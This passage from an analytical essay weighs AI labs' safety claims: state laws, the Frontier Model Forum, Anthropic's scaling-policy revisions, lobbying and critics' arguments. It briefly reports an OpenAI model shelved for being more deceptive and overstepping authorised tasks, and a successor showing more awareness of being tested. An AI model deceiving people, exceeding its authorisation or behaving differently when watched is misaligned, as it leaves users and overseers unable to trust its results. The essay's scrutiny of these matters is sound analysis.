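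| Illinois's SB 315, from 2027, with audits from 2028 | Whether a lab that must have an audit has appointed an auditor, if it or the state discloses this | Whether the lab's conduct matches its claims |

None of these laws would automatically have revealed the weaknesses in monitoring that METR found, because a lab can have weak monitoring without an incident to report. But the state laws make it a violation for a lab to keep quiet about an accident, and they protect employees who report one. Under a voluntary scheme, a lab's silence could mean either that it had no accident or that it chose not to disclose one.

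These companies could easily afford the fine for breaking a rule once. A $1 million penalty is 0.2 per cent of the revenue at which New York's law begins to apply, and a much smaller share of the leading labs' revenue. The greater deterrent is probably the investigation, which could put internal documents in front of a court, as lawsuits eventually did with the tobacco companies.

The laws also provide a comparison for the Accord. If audits under the laws in 2028 find serious problems that the voluntary auditors missed in 2027, the voluntary audits were most likely narrower in scope or less independent. This comparison will be possible only if the laws survive until then. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, criticises a draft federal bill from Anthropic partly because it would have overridden so much state law.

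### The Frontier Model Forum as the hard case

The Frontier Model Forum is harder to check than any single lab. One of its main purposes is to let competitors warn one another about attacks and dangerous capabilities, which members will do only if they trust that the details won't leak. Publishing a new way to bypass a lab's safeguards could also teach attackers to use it. An active forum would therefore look much like an idle one from outside, so the lack of visible results is almost no evidence either way.

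The Forum has published papers on testing models and writing safety frameworks. It and philanthropic partners set up a fund of more than $10 million for outside safety research. In March 2025 it announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Members' lawyers have therefore approved a channel for sharing warnings. The public does not know how many warnings members have sent through it, or whether nearly all of them came from one member.

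The Forum could report each year how many warnings it passed on, how many members sent at least one, and combined figures on how quickly members block shared attacks. Naming the members that sent none would put more pressure on them but might make them leave, so the Forum could begin with totals.

The initiative could also borrow a method from Glasswing's ledger by publishing a code computed from each warning on the day a member sends it, then revealing the text once every member has blocked the attack. Outsiders would then know that the warning existed on that date, but not whether anyone acted on it. Members could also pad the list with trivial warnings, so someone would still have to read a sample.

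Aviation offers a model for an independent checker. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report mistakes and near misses in confidence to NASA, which does not regulate them. NASA removes the names and publishes the lessons. A university or a government testing institute could do the same for AI labs, reading every warning they share and reporting each year on whether the exchange was useful. The Forum's own staff could not do this convincingly, because the member companies fund the Forum.

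Until something like this exists, a lab's membership is not evidence of safety, but outsiders can run a rough test of whether members share and use warnings. When one member announces that it has blocked an attack, researchers can try the same attack on the other members' models a month later. If the attack regularly still works, members are either not sending warnings or not using them. If it regularly fails, the other labs may have received a warning, or they may have read the announcement.

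## Watching what the lab does when safety is expensive

Outside checks can establish what a lab has done, but not what it will do once safety loses it customers. The best guide to that is how the lab acted in the past when the safe choice was expensive. Most safety work doesn't provide this evidence. For example, training a model not to delete a customer's files also improves the product, so a lab that cared only about sales would do it too. A safety measure is a costly signal only if it costs the lab more than it brings back in sales, publicity or goodwill.

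### Estimating the cost

Multiplying a model's expected monthly sales by the months of delay can give a poor estimate of what the delay cost the lab. For example, if a new model would add $200 million a month in sales and the lab holds it back for two months, the lab appears to give up $400 million (the figures are invented). But if the lab also releases the next model two months later than planned, this one stays on sale for as long as it would have anyway, and the lab loses mainly the customers who went elsewhere in the meantime. If a rival launches something better during the delay, the loss could be well over $400 million. The estimate should also subtract whatever the lab gained from the delay, such as avoiding an embarrassing launch.

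| Cost | How to estimate it | Why it may be smaller than it looks |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Extra monthly sales after comparable launches, times the months of delay | Customers wait, or keep paying for the older model |
| Delay | Weeks lost against a schedule that existed before the safety problem | The model was not ready anyway |
| Compute | Chip-hours given to safety work, at rental prices and as a share of the lab's total | The lab counts work it would have done for its products |
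| Freedom to lobby | The cost of obeying a rule the lab has publicly backed, times the chance that its support gets the rule passed | The rule has no chance, or hurts rivals more |

Outsiders seldom have exact figures, but they can often tell a cost of a few million dollars from one of several hundred million. If a lab raises billions, accepting the smaller cost is weak evidence of its commitment to safety.

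### Anthropic's promise to pause

The best-documented case is a promise that Anthropic withdrew before it had led to a pause. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels, each with its own required safeguards. The levels were loosely based on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Anthropic committed to pause training or delay release whenever its models advanced faster than its ability to meet those requirements. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to pause.

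In its 2023 policy, Anthropic wrote that it could imagine loosening its rules only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. It added in a footnote that it would not be acceptable for its language models to pose a catastrophic risk just because other companies' models did.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) contained a much broader exception than before. If another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards because it would be adding little to the total risk. It would then have to acknowledge how high the total risk was and press the US government for regulation. This turned an excuse Anthropic had rejected in 2023 into an exemption, again in a footnote. Until Anthropic used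 that exemption, it still had to pause training if a new model needed stronger security than the company had in place.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced this arrangement on 24 February 2026.

| | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards are not ready for a new model | Use interim measures or, failing that, withdraw the model or pause training | Assess the risk in a public report and explain any decision to proceed; delay only in two situations that depend on competitors |
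| Security against theft by states | A requirement at higher capability levels | A recommendation to the whole industry |
| Existing safeguards against chemical and biological misuse | A requirement | A requirement, whatever competitors do |
| A model that could replace an entry-level researcher | Anthropic must argue in writing that it has reduced the risks of misalignment to acceptable levels | No such threshold, only a higher one for a dramatic speeding-up of AI research |
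| Public plans | Updates on planned tests and safeguards | A "Frontier Safety Roadmap" of goals that Anthropic grades itself on but does not treat as binding |
| Notice of changes to the policy | Before they take effect | Before or on the day they take effect |

Anthropic will still delay a highly capable model in two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for its safety, in which case Anthropic must match them. The company concedes that it will often lack the information to know whether either situation applies, so a lab that wanted to go ahead could nearly always find the evidence insufficient.

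Anthropic has revised the policy four more times since. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, states that the company would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances too. This adds little, because a company can pause whether or not its policy mentions it. More importantly, Anthropic's governance trust can now demand an outside review of a risk report and must approve the reviewers, and Anthropic must disclose when it has redacted something. But it now has to show the unredacted report to at least 200 employees, whereas version 3.0 promised it to all staff with regular clearance.

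Anthropic has defined its threshold for automated research three different ways in under five months. Under the July definition, AI could dramatically speed up research without crossing the threshold, as long as other factors slowed progress enough to keep the overall pace steady. Anthropic says it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, which has proved hard to define. That may well be true, but the changes still give outsiders a reason to keep the older definitions and check new models against those as well.

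### The collective-action argument

Anthropic's main argument for version 3.0 is that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If one paused development to build safeguards while the others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy.

Whether one lab's pause reduces the total risk depends on how its rivals react. In an invented example, three labs each create a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe, roughly 3 per cent in all. If one pauses and nothing else changes, the total falls to about 2 per cent. If the pause leads the other two to hurry, and each one's risk rises to 1.5 per cent, the total returns to about 3 per cent. Nobody has measured how rivals react when a frontier lab pauses, but Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, thinks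 that some companies close behind the leaders would treat a pause as an opportunity.

Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) also argues that the old policy made it harder to assess models honestly. Declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold could have forced Anthropic to stop, so he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models had not crossed it, though he doesn't think the company made unreasonable calls. This resembles Lyon and Maxwell's model of greenwashing, in which harsher penalties lead some firms to disclose less. Instead of removing the penalty, Anthropic could have kept the promise and let somebody outside the company decide when a model had crossed the threshold.

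The thresholds were also hard to apply. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) describes a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models pass most of the quick tests, so Anthropic can't argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials finish. At the highest levels, the safeguards may not be achievable. Anthropic cites a report by RAND, a research institute, which found that security against the most capable states is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from government agencies.

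These are good reasons to doubt that Anthropic could have kept the whole promise. They are weaker reasons for changing it in 2026, because the company knew in 2023 that it had competitors and had considered what to do about them. Karnofsky himself says that the poor prospects for regulation were not a recent discovery, and that he mainly wanted to correct design flaws. He also disclosed in *We're Not Ready* (2023) that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in the company through the marriage.

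### How firm the promise had seemed

Anthropic always reserved the right to revise the policy. Critics say that its staff nonetheless presented the promise to pause as binding, and that the company benefited. In 2023, Anthropic employee Evan Hubinger published a post called *RSPs are pauses done right*. When somebody complained that the policy was unclear about when Anthropic would pause, Hubinger replied that the conditions were very clear and that the critic could not have read the policy. Mowshowitz reproduces the exchange in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026).

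Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wrote in the forum's discussion of Karnofsky's post that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Another commenter said that people had made career decisions because of it. Hubinger answered that he had only said where the lines were, not that Anthropic would never move them. Habryka does not count a policy as a commitment if the company can change it at any time.

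Karnofsky accepts that it was easy to get the impression of a binding promise and that "Anthropic is responsible for that". He questions how many people relied on it, and says he has seen few specifics about who promised what to whom. Private conversations are hard to verify, but in the written exchange with Hubinger, at least one employee publicly defended the promise as clear and firm.

Several of the harshest critics do not think Anthropic should have kept the promise. Habryka calls the old policy unworkable and says that abandoning it was right, but wants the company held to account for having made it. Mowshowitz likewise credits Anthropic with admitting the change in advance instead of quietly ignoring the policy later. Their complaint is about trust, and it is hard to escape. If the promise was firm, Anthropic broke it. If Anthropic could always revoke it, people gave the company credit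 for a restraint that it had never accepted. On either reading, its new promises deserve less weight than the old ones got. (The November statement calling Anthropic unsafe also cites this change.)

### From negative to more positive: GovAI's assessment

Williams and Freund of GovAI, an institute that studies AI governance, changed their minds about version 3.0 as they examined it. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, they describe their initial reaction as "rather negative". They thought that dropping the promise made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would also have been a credible warning, and might have prompted governments to act. A report that calls the risk too high while defending the release would not have the same effect.

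Their view improved for several reasons. Anthropic had not lowered any safeguard already in place. The risk reports would cover some models that only staff could use and explain why the company was going ahead, which no other lab did in a structured way. Williams and Freund also preferred an open change to the alternatives, which were to keep the promise and fall behind, or to keep it and rely on the exemption. Relying on the exemption would have tempted Anthropic to argue that its contribution to the risk was small even when it was not.

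They had also never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, so they did not think much had been lost. That is a reasonable way to predict risk but a poor way to judge whether a lab keeps its word, because withdrawing a promise would count less against the lab if fewer people had believed it.

Williams and Freund still criticized Anthropic for setting its own goals, grading its own progress and deciding what to redact. They argued that it could have bound itself to less demanding commitments, such as a minimum number of staff for the Roadmap's goals or a board vote before releasing models above a certain capability. They also worried that other companies would copy the weaker promise without the new reports. They think whether the change does good overall depends on how Anthropic carries it out and how other companies respond.

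Anthropic has since gone beyond its policy's requirements for outside review by giving METR the access that led to critical public findings. Progress on the Roadmap is harder to interpret. According to Anthropic's log of policy updates (2026), by April the company had met two goals by launching some ambitious security research projects and completing an internal report on data retention. Both goals track activity, and meeting them doesn't show that the models have become harder to steal or misuse.

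### Telling an honest revision from a retreat

New policies need revising, so a change is not in itself a bad sign. An honest revision is easier to tell from a retreat if you know how much notice the lab gave, what reasons it offered, how close it was to hitting the constraint, and what it replaced the promise with.

Anthropic gave almost no public notice, since version 3.0 took effect the day the company announced it. A month's notice would have let outsiders object while the old promise was still in force. Anthropic explained its reasons in unusual detail, including what had failed. It is useful to ask whether any such reason was already true when the lab made the promise. If it was, the lab either should have known it couldn't keep the promise or has found keeping it more burdensome than it expected.

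The case looks worst on timing. On 10 February Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for replacing an entry-level researcher, but that ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult". Two weeks later it abolished the threshold, along with the written safety case that crossing it would have required. In Anthropic's defence, Karnofsky had been pressing for changes for about a year, and the company had just published a report on the risk of sabotage by that model. Karnofsky rightly argues that waiting until the last possible moment would have sent a worse signal, but by his own account the constraint was already close enough to distort the company's work every day.

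Some earlier revisions had the same problem on a smaller scale. Version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May 2025, narrowed the security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders, in the same month that Anthropic first had to meet that standard. Anthropic said that the few employees able to steal a model made little difference to the risk. In October 2024 it disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days late under a rule that required them every three months. It changed the interval to six months, saying that the shorter one led to rushed work. A critic quoted in *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* objected that the 2024 version left "practically nothing" defined in advance. Each of these changes is defensible, and Anthropic disclosed them all. But a company learning about risk would presumably sometimes find a rule too lax and tighten it even when that was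 burdensome. The trust's new powers are a tightening, but they have so far placed little burden on the company.

A pause would have restrained Anthropic directly, whereas the risk report that replaces it restrains the company only if a government, a customer or the board acts on what the report reveals. Version 3.0 is most fairly described as a retreat on restraint, which Anthropic explained openly, and a real gain in transparency. Mowshowitz has said he will publicly admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever pauses for an extended period at serious cost.

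### A model OpenAI shelved and computing power it promised

OpenAI did these in the opposite order, first breaking a promise and then doing something costly. In July 2023 it announced a team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The team's leaders, Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, wrote in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) that OpenAI would dedicate 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then to the problem over four years.

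Both left in May 2024 and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that it had been struggling to get computing power. Unnamed people familiar with the team told Fortune that it had never received anything close to 20 per cent and that the company had repeatedly turned down its requests (Kahn, 2024).

The promise was smaller than it sounded, because it covered a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by mid-2023. If the company's computing power then grew fivefold, the same amount would be 4 per cent of the total, and less in any one year if OpenAI handed it over gradually. Outsiders also had no public account to check. A lab that meant to keep such a promise could have published how it would count the 20 per cent and reported the figure every quarter. Spending on chips is one of the easier costs to measure, so the lack of a figure is a bad sign.

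In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised.

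This is better evidence than the 2023 announcement, because OpenAI made a sacrifice at the time instead of promising to make one later. The sacrifice was moderate, though, because OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so customers waited only weeks. Companies that let AI agents work in their systems also don't want a model that deceives them or exceeds its instructions, so commercial caution might have led to the same decision. Shelving the model would have been far more informative if its fault had been one that customers would never notice, such as a slightly greater ability to help with weapons.

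OpenAI reports in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) that the model it released afterwards scored about the same as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplaces. That suggests the company did not simply lower its standard to get a model out. But the system card, which Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), also recorded more signs that the model knew when it was being tested, which makes its good results less reassuring. The public also can't compare those results in detail with the shelved model's.

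The two episodes are three years apart, and the people who ran the superalignment team have left, so neither episode alone is enough to judge OpenAI by. Together they support Mowshowitz's general point that labs deserve more trust for taking a stand now than for promising to take one later. His example is Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of War, in which he thinks the company earned credit by standing up for what it believed. That dispute was over military uses of its models, so it is weaker evidence of whether Anthropic would give up its place in the race to build them.

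### Withholding Claude Mythos Preview

Six weeks after version 3.0 of its policy came out, Anthropic decided not to sell Mythos Preview to the public because of the risk of cyberattacks. None of the policy's capability thresholds required this. Williams and Freund had noticed that version 3.0 dropped the earlier references to cyber operations, which Anthropic had listed only as a capability it was still assessing. The policy was therefore a poor guide to Anthropic's conduct here. Because the restriction was voluntary, it is more informative than compliance with a rule would have been.

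Anthropic temporarily gave up general sales of its most capable model, but it is unclear how much revenue it lost by doing so. The model's high price suggests that it was expensive to run, so Anthropic may not have had the computing power to serve everyone anyway. The company also expected competitors to have similar models soon, which limited how long the restriction could last.

Anthropic also gained a lot. Calling a model too dangerous to release advertises its capabilities, particularly when the announcement includes its test scores. The partners in Project Glasswing were among the world's largest software buyers. By the time their free credits ran out, their engineers would have built tools and habits around Claude that made it harder to switch to a rival.

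A lab that cared mainly about its image might well have imposed the same restriction. Suppose a substantive lab had an 80 per cent chance of doing so and a reputational one had a 50 per cent chance. Someone who started at even odds should then be only about 62 per cent confident that the lab is substantive, even though the restriction attracted so much attention.

Anthropic's later conduct can make its motives clearer. Keeping a restriction after a competitor began selling an equally capable model without one would count in its favour, because by then the publicity would be over and the lost sales would be larger. Lifting the restriction would not prove bad faith, though, since it might do little good by then. Partners can check how dependent they have become on Anthropic by running the same work on another company's model. If Anthropic makes it easy for them to take their tools and results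 elsewhere, the commercial explanation becomes weaker.

### What labs say in public and what they lobby for

If a lab cannot safely slow down alone, it should want a law that slows everyone. Williams and Freund make this point about Anthropic, and they thought its efforts lagged behind its own argument. Semafor reported in February that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested no company could slow development without regulators. Lobbying shows whether a lab acts on that view, because fewer people watch it and it affects rules the lab would have to obey.

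A lab's public position and its private lobbying have differed before. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the US Senate that the government should consider licensing powerful models. A month later *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023), an article in TIME, revealed that the company had privately urged European officials not to treat general-purpose systems like its own as high-risk by default. Someone could in principle want both licences for future models and light rules for present ones, but the public had heard only about the stricter position.

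In 2026 the public statements became much stronger. In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort on ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, with support from Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. In November Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) set out the details, including compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one.

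Between these two statements, on 16 October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) describes the objections. Safety advocates thought the bill was weaker than the main one already before Congress. Evaluators would not have needed a licence. The government could have blocked a model only by persuading a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, which would be very hard to do in time. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic replied that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it.

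A private draft that is weaker than the lab's public position is evidence, but not proof, that the public position is meant to help its reputation. Anthropic may have been asking for what it thought Congress would pass, and a weak law can be better than none. Amodei's November plan was stricter about blocking models than the leaked draft, but the public can't tell whether Anthropic had always wanted this or was responding to the backlash. The next draft will help to settle that question, because readers can check whether it contains the power to block training and the 60-to-90-day wait, or whether these appear only in the essay.

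Support for regulation can also be self-interested. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company shapes the rules to suit itself. An established lab with a large compliance staff may find audits easier to handle than a smaller competitor would. Readers can test for this by asking which provision would hurt the sponsor most. A compulsory wait before using a new model for research would hurt the leading labs more than anyone, so if one of them lobbied hard for it, that would suggest its support was sincere. Anthropic would give up little by supporting a duty to publish documents it already publishes.

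Campaign spending also reflects these preferences. Leading the Future, a group that opposes strict state rules on AI, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its first target was Alex Bores, a candidate who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act. Meta put tens of millions of dollars into groups of its own. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. The industry's groups did poorly in the November elections and the pro-safety groups did well, according to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026).

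Brockman donated his own money, not OpenAI's, so his donations don't prove the company is insincere when Altman calls for a slower pace. But they give legislators a reason to ask OpenAI whether it supports the laws that its president's money is helping to defeat. Anthropic's donation is consistent with its public position, but it also helps candidates who may be grateful to the company later.

A firm may also oppose a safety bill in good faith, because bills can be badly drafted, require tests that don't work or impose costs out of proportion to the danger. California's SB 1047, which would have made developers of the largest models adopt safety plans and face liability for certain disasters, divided people who cared about safety. In 2024 OpenAI opposed it and argued that the federal government should set such rules. Anthropic asked for amendments and, after legislators made many of them,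 wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The governor vetoed it.

Anthropic seems to have acted more in good faith there, because it said what changes it wanted and changed its position when it got many of them. But one of its requests was to limit the state's power to act before any harm had occurred, which is when a safety law is most useful. OpenAI's preference for one national law was also reasonable, but that objection gets weaker each year that no such law exists. A company could make the objection more convincing by naming a federal bill it supports and agreeing to accept state rules if Congress doesn't pass the bill by a certain date.

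Much of the evidence is public. American companies must file quarterly reports on their federal lobbying, which list what they spent and which bills they discussed, but not which side they took. Letters to legislators often show their position. An evaluator can also ask a lab whether it supports a particular bill, which clauses it wants removed, and whether it will publish the amendments it has proposed in private.

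## Stating a mixed judgement that others can trust

Checking a lab's promises, results, auditors and lobbying will probably produce mixed findings. For example, maintainers have fixed hundreds of flaws that Anthropic reported, but the bill Anthropic privately circulated in Congress was weaker than what its chief executive later asked for in public. Reporting both findings can sound like a refusal to decide. The judgement is more useful and easier to trust if the writer explains which question each finding answers.

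### When both verdicts can be true

"This helps" is usually a claim about effects, and "this is public relations" is usually a claim about motives, so both can be true. Praise and criticism may also concern different things, as when someone thinks that Glasswing is a good project run by a reckless company. Or they may apply different standards, as when Mowshowitz writes that one can be "the best given the alternatives, and insufficient to meet the moment".

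An initiative can also do good now and harm later. Suppose a repair programme prevents $10 billion of damage, and a law under discussion would prevent $100 billion (both figures are invented). If the programme makes the law 5 percentage points less likely to pass, the expected loss is $5 billion and the programme is still worth having. If it makes the law 15 points less likely to pass, the expected loss is $15 billion and the programme does more harm than good. Its supporters and critics might agree about the repairs and disagree only about how legislators will react, in which case they would know to look for evidence about that.

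Some pairs of claims do conflict. A critic cannot say that Glasswing has achieved nothing and also welcome its fixing of flaws. The critic has to drop one claim or narrow it, perhaps by saying that Glasswing fixed few flaws for the money spent. Conflicts are harder to notice when two criticisms seem to support each other but assume different facts.

### What Schneier and Ottenheimer objected to

Bruce Schneier has published two verdicts on Glasswing. In April, in *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, Schneier and Lie (2026) called Glasswing in many respects the kind of responsible disclosure that security researchers had long wanted, and saw the decision to hold the model back as "evidence of seriousness". But they complained that Anthropic had shown the public only the model's successes, and not how often it flagged sound code as vulnerable. They asked for performance figures, independent audits and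 funded access for academic researchers.

Schneier and Lie also worried about which software would benefit. Models work best on code that resembles their training data, such as the code of major browsers, and the companies that make this software got access first. Medical devices and industrial control systems are less familiar to the model. An attacker who knows those systems well could supply the missing expertise, but Anthropic's engineers might not be able to.

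By June, Schneier was less generous. He called Glasswing a "fantastic PR move" and welcomed the flaws it had found, but objected that almost none had been fixed. He also thought something about the data was "fishy" and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing the details.

Schneier can welcome the discoveries and call the launch good publicity without contradicting himself, but if he distrusts the data, he should also doubt the number of flaws found. In April, he and Lie had said only that the size of Mythos's advance was unclear. In June, he stated flatly that Mythos was no better than other models, without citing any new comparison. One reader commented that nobody could make that claim without the data Anthropic was withholding. Schneier could have said instead that Anthropic had not proved its model was better.

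By then Anthropic had also published part of what Schneier and Lie had requested, including the share of reviewed findings that outside firms confirmed as real. This did not establish how many false alarms maintainers receive, as curl's experience shows. But Schneier's demand for the rest would have been more persuasive if he had acknowledged the partial answer.

The security writer Davi Ottenheimer was much harsher in *Cartel or Not?* (2026), arguing that Anthropic broke disclosure norms that date back to 1988, when the first computer emergency response team began work after the Morris worm attack. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, tells the vendor privately and gives it 90 days to fix the flaw. After the patch comes out, the team publishes enough detail for others to reproduce the finding. Anthropic instead ran a publicity campaign before most patches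 existed, chose a group of large companies and gave them credits for its own product. Ottenheimer adds that Anthropic's technical document measured the model's skill at attacking software but did not measure any repairs.

Ottenheimer was right that the launch needed repair figures, which Anthropic began to publish in May. He also raised a doubt about the Firefox test, in which Mythos Preview produced 181 working attacks in 250 trials, or 72.4 per cent. When Anthropic excluded the two bugs that accounted for most of the successes, the rate was 4.4 per cent. The lower figure makes the test much weaker evidence that the model can exploit a wide range of flaws. When a reader could not find these numbers, Ottenheimer replied with the pages and charts that contain them.

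Ottenheimer goes too far in claiming that Anthropic did the opposite of what every established norm requires. Its rules for reporting flaws are much like Project Zero's, which is why Schneier and Lie could describe the same programme as responsible disclosure. His criticisms of the publicity, the choice of partners and the funding are stronger.

Ottenheimer's charge that Glasswing is a cartel is weaker still. Glasswing's partners compete with one another, and he fears that they could learn about unpatched flaws in each other's products. He cites a 2024 court filing in which the US Justice Department argued that companies can harm competition by exchanging information through an intermediary. The risk is worth investigating, but he does not show that any partner passed on such information or agreed to restrict competition, and he acknowledges that he is not a lawyer.

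Two of Ottenheimer's arguments also rest on conflicting assumptions. He suggests that smaller public models already match what Mythos can do, which would leave the consortium without a purpose. He also objects that early access to Mythos gives partners an unfair advantage, but that advantage is small if public models are just as good. He cannot rely fully on both arguments, but he could avoid the conflict by arguing that either Anthropic exaggerated the danger or it gave large companies a valuable head start.

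### Why other experts defended the restriction

Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook who now works at the security firm Corridor, called Glasswing "a big deal, and really necessary". In *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, he told Platformer that in about six months, models anyone can download would match the leading ones at finding bugs. He said criminals could then find and use flaws cheaply and without leaving traces for the police. Willison also supported giving the software industry time to prepare.

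*Why Anthropic was right to form Project Glasswing*, a commentary in SC Media, argues that publishing details of the flaws Anthropic had found would have helped attackers, because by Anthropic's account more than 99 per cent of them were still unpatched. Critics cite the lack of patches as a failure of the programme. Both arguments can be sound, because unpatched flaws are a reason to keep the details secret and also to spend more on repairs.

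One can defend the restriction without approving of the power it gives Anthropic. Platformer reports the worry that one private company now holds powerful ways to attack almost every well-known program, which also makes it a more attractive target for theft. Just Security warns of geopolitical tensions when only a few get access to a far better model.

The main disagreements are about facts that further evidence could help to settle.

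| View | What it rests on | What would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Schneier and Lie, April: a responsible step with too little evidence | Anthropic's selected examples and the model's likely weakness on unfamiliar software | Full false-alarm rates, independent audits and good results on specialist systems |
| Schneier, June: useful discoveries, good publicity and no special model | Few patches and missing data | A fair test in which public models miss most of the flaws |
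| Ottenheimer: marketing that broke professional norms | Past disclosure practice and the structure of the launch | Many timely repairs, and evidence that partners gained no unfair advantage |
| Stamos, in Platformer: a necessary head start | A forecast that freely available models would soon catch up | Evidence that they had already caught up in April |

Stamos's six months ended in October, so a fair test should include both current downloadable models and those available in April. Rapid improvement since then would support Stamos, while good results from the older models would support Schneier.

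### The statement calling Anthropic unsafe

On 18 November, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Anthropic went public the next day, raising more than $81 billion, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The statement concludes that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company". Its central argument is that Anthropic warns about recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI, while racing to achieve it first. The signers also accuse the company of using safety to attract investors and staff, quietly weakening its pledges and lobbying for rules that suit it.

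The signers are unusually varied. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) lists safety researchers, AI ethicists, supporters of open-source software and accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible. The psychologist Steven Pinker, the economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and several winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics signed. By 24 November there were more than 1,000 signatures.

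This variety among the signers makes it unlikely that one faction's interests explain the whole campaign. But the signers did not each investigate the charges independently, and they may have agreed for different reasons. A safety researcher may fear that Anthropic is moving too fast, while an accelerationist may dislike the rules it supports. A famous mathematician's signature adds little evidence about lobbying. It is better to check each charge separately.

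Anthropic markets itself as safe. Nolan (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that the company's president, Daniela Amodei, stressed its "safety-first" culture at the stock exchange just before trading began. That supports the charge of branding, though a company can advertise a quality it really has. In its prospectus, Anthropic also warned investors that advanced AI might pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Constantin reports the Center's claim that Anthropic also pitched self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage. A reader can test that charge by comparing the prospectus's passages on risk with those on growth.

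Anthropic did weaken its pledge to pause, but it announced and explained the February change, so "quietly" better describes the exemption it added in a footnote in 2025. On lobbying, the leaked federal bill supports the critics, but Anthropic also backed California's SB 53, which counts against a claim that it always tries to weaken regulation.

The conclusion depends on what "safe" means, which the statement does not define. If a safe company must be able to show that it can control the systems it is trying to build, neither Anthropic nor its competitors qualify. If "safe" means safer than other leading labs, the Future of Life Institute's index suggests that Anthropic does qualify, because it ranks Anthropic first of nine. Two of the Institute's leaders, Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, signed the statement. This is consistent with the index, which gives Anthropic only a C+, because a company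 can be safer than its competitors and still be unable to show that it can control its systems.

A signer can also credit Anthropic's research. They might use one of its methods for detecting deception in models, welcome the Firefox repairs, and still believe that Anthropic's race to build more powerful AI creates more danger than this work removes. They would be inconsistent only if they also claimed that all of Anthropic's safety work was worthless. Some may argue that good research increases the danger by making a reckless company look respectable. That position is also coherent, but it needs evidence that the research helped Anthropic attract staff or investors it would not otherwise have had.

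Ten days after the statement, Nolan quoted a spokesperson who defended Anthropic's strategy but did not expressly reply to the statement. The company wants a "race to the top", in which it shows that a careful lab can succeed and so pushes others to compete on safety. This strategy reduces risk only if the improvements at rival labs outweigh the danger Anthropic adds by speeding up the AI race. Several companies published safety frameworks after Anthropic did, but rivals can copy a weaker promise as easily as a stronger one. The spokesperson's answer does not address the charges about pledges and lobbying.

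Anthropic's earlier defence of its record was also general. In September, after a researcher resigned over safety, a spokesperson told City AM that the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" (*Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*). According to the article, the company also said its Responsible Scaling Policy sets out when to slow development. Since the February revision, the policy has done so only in a narrow sense.

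### Tests of a critic's credibility

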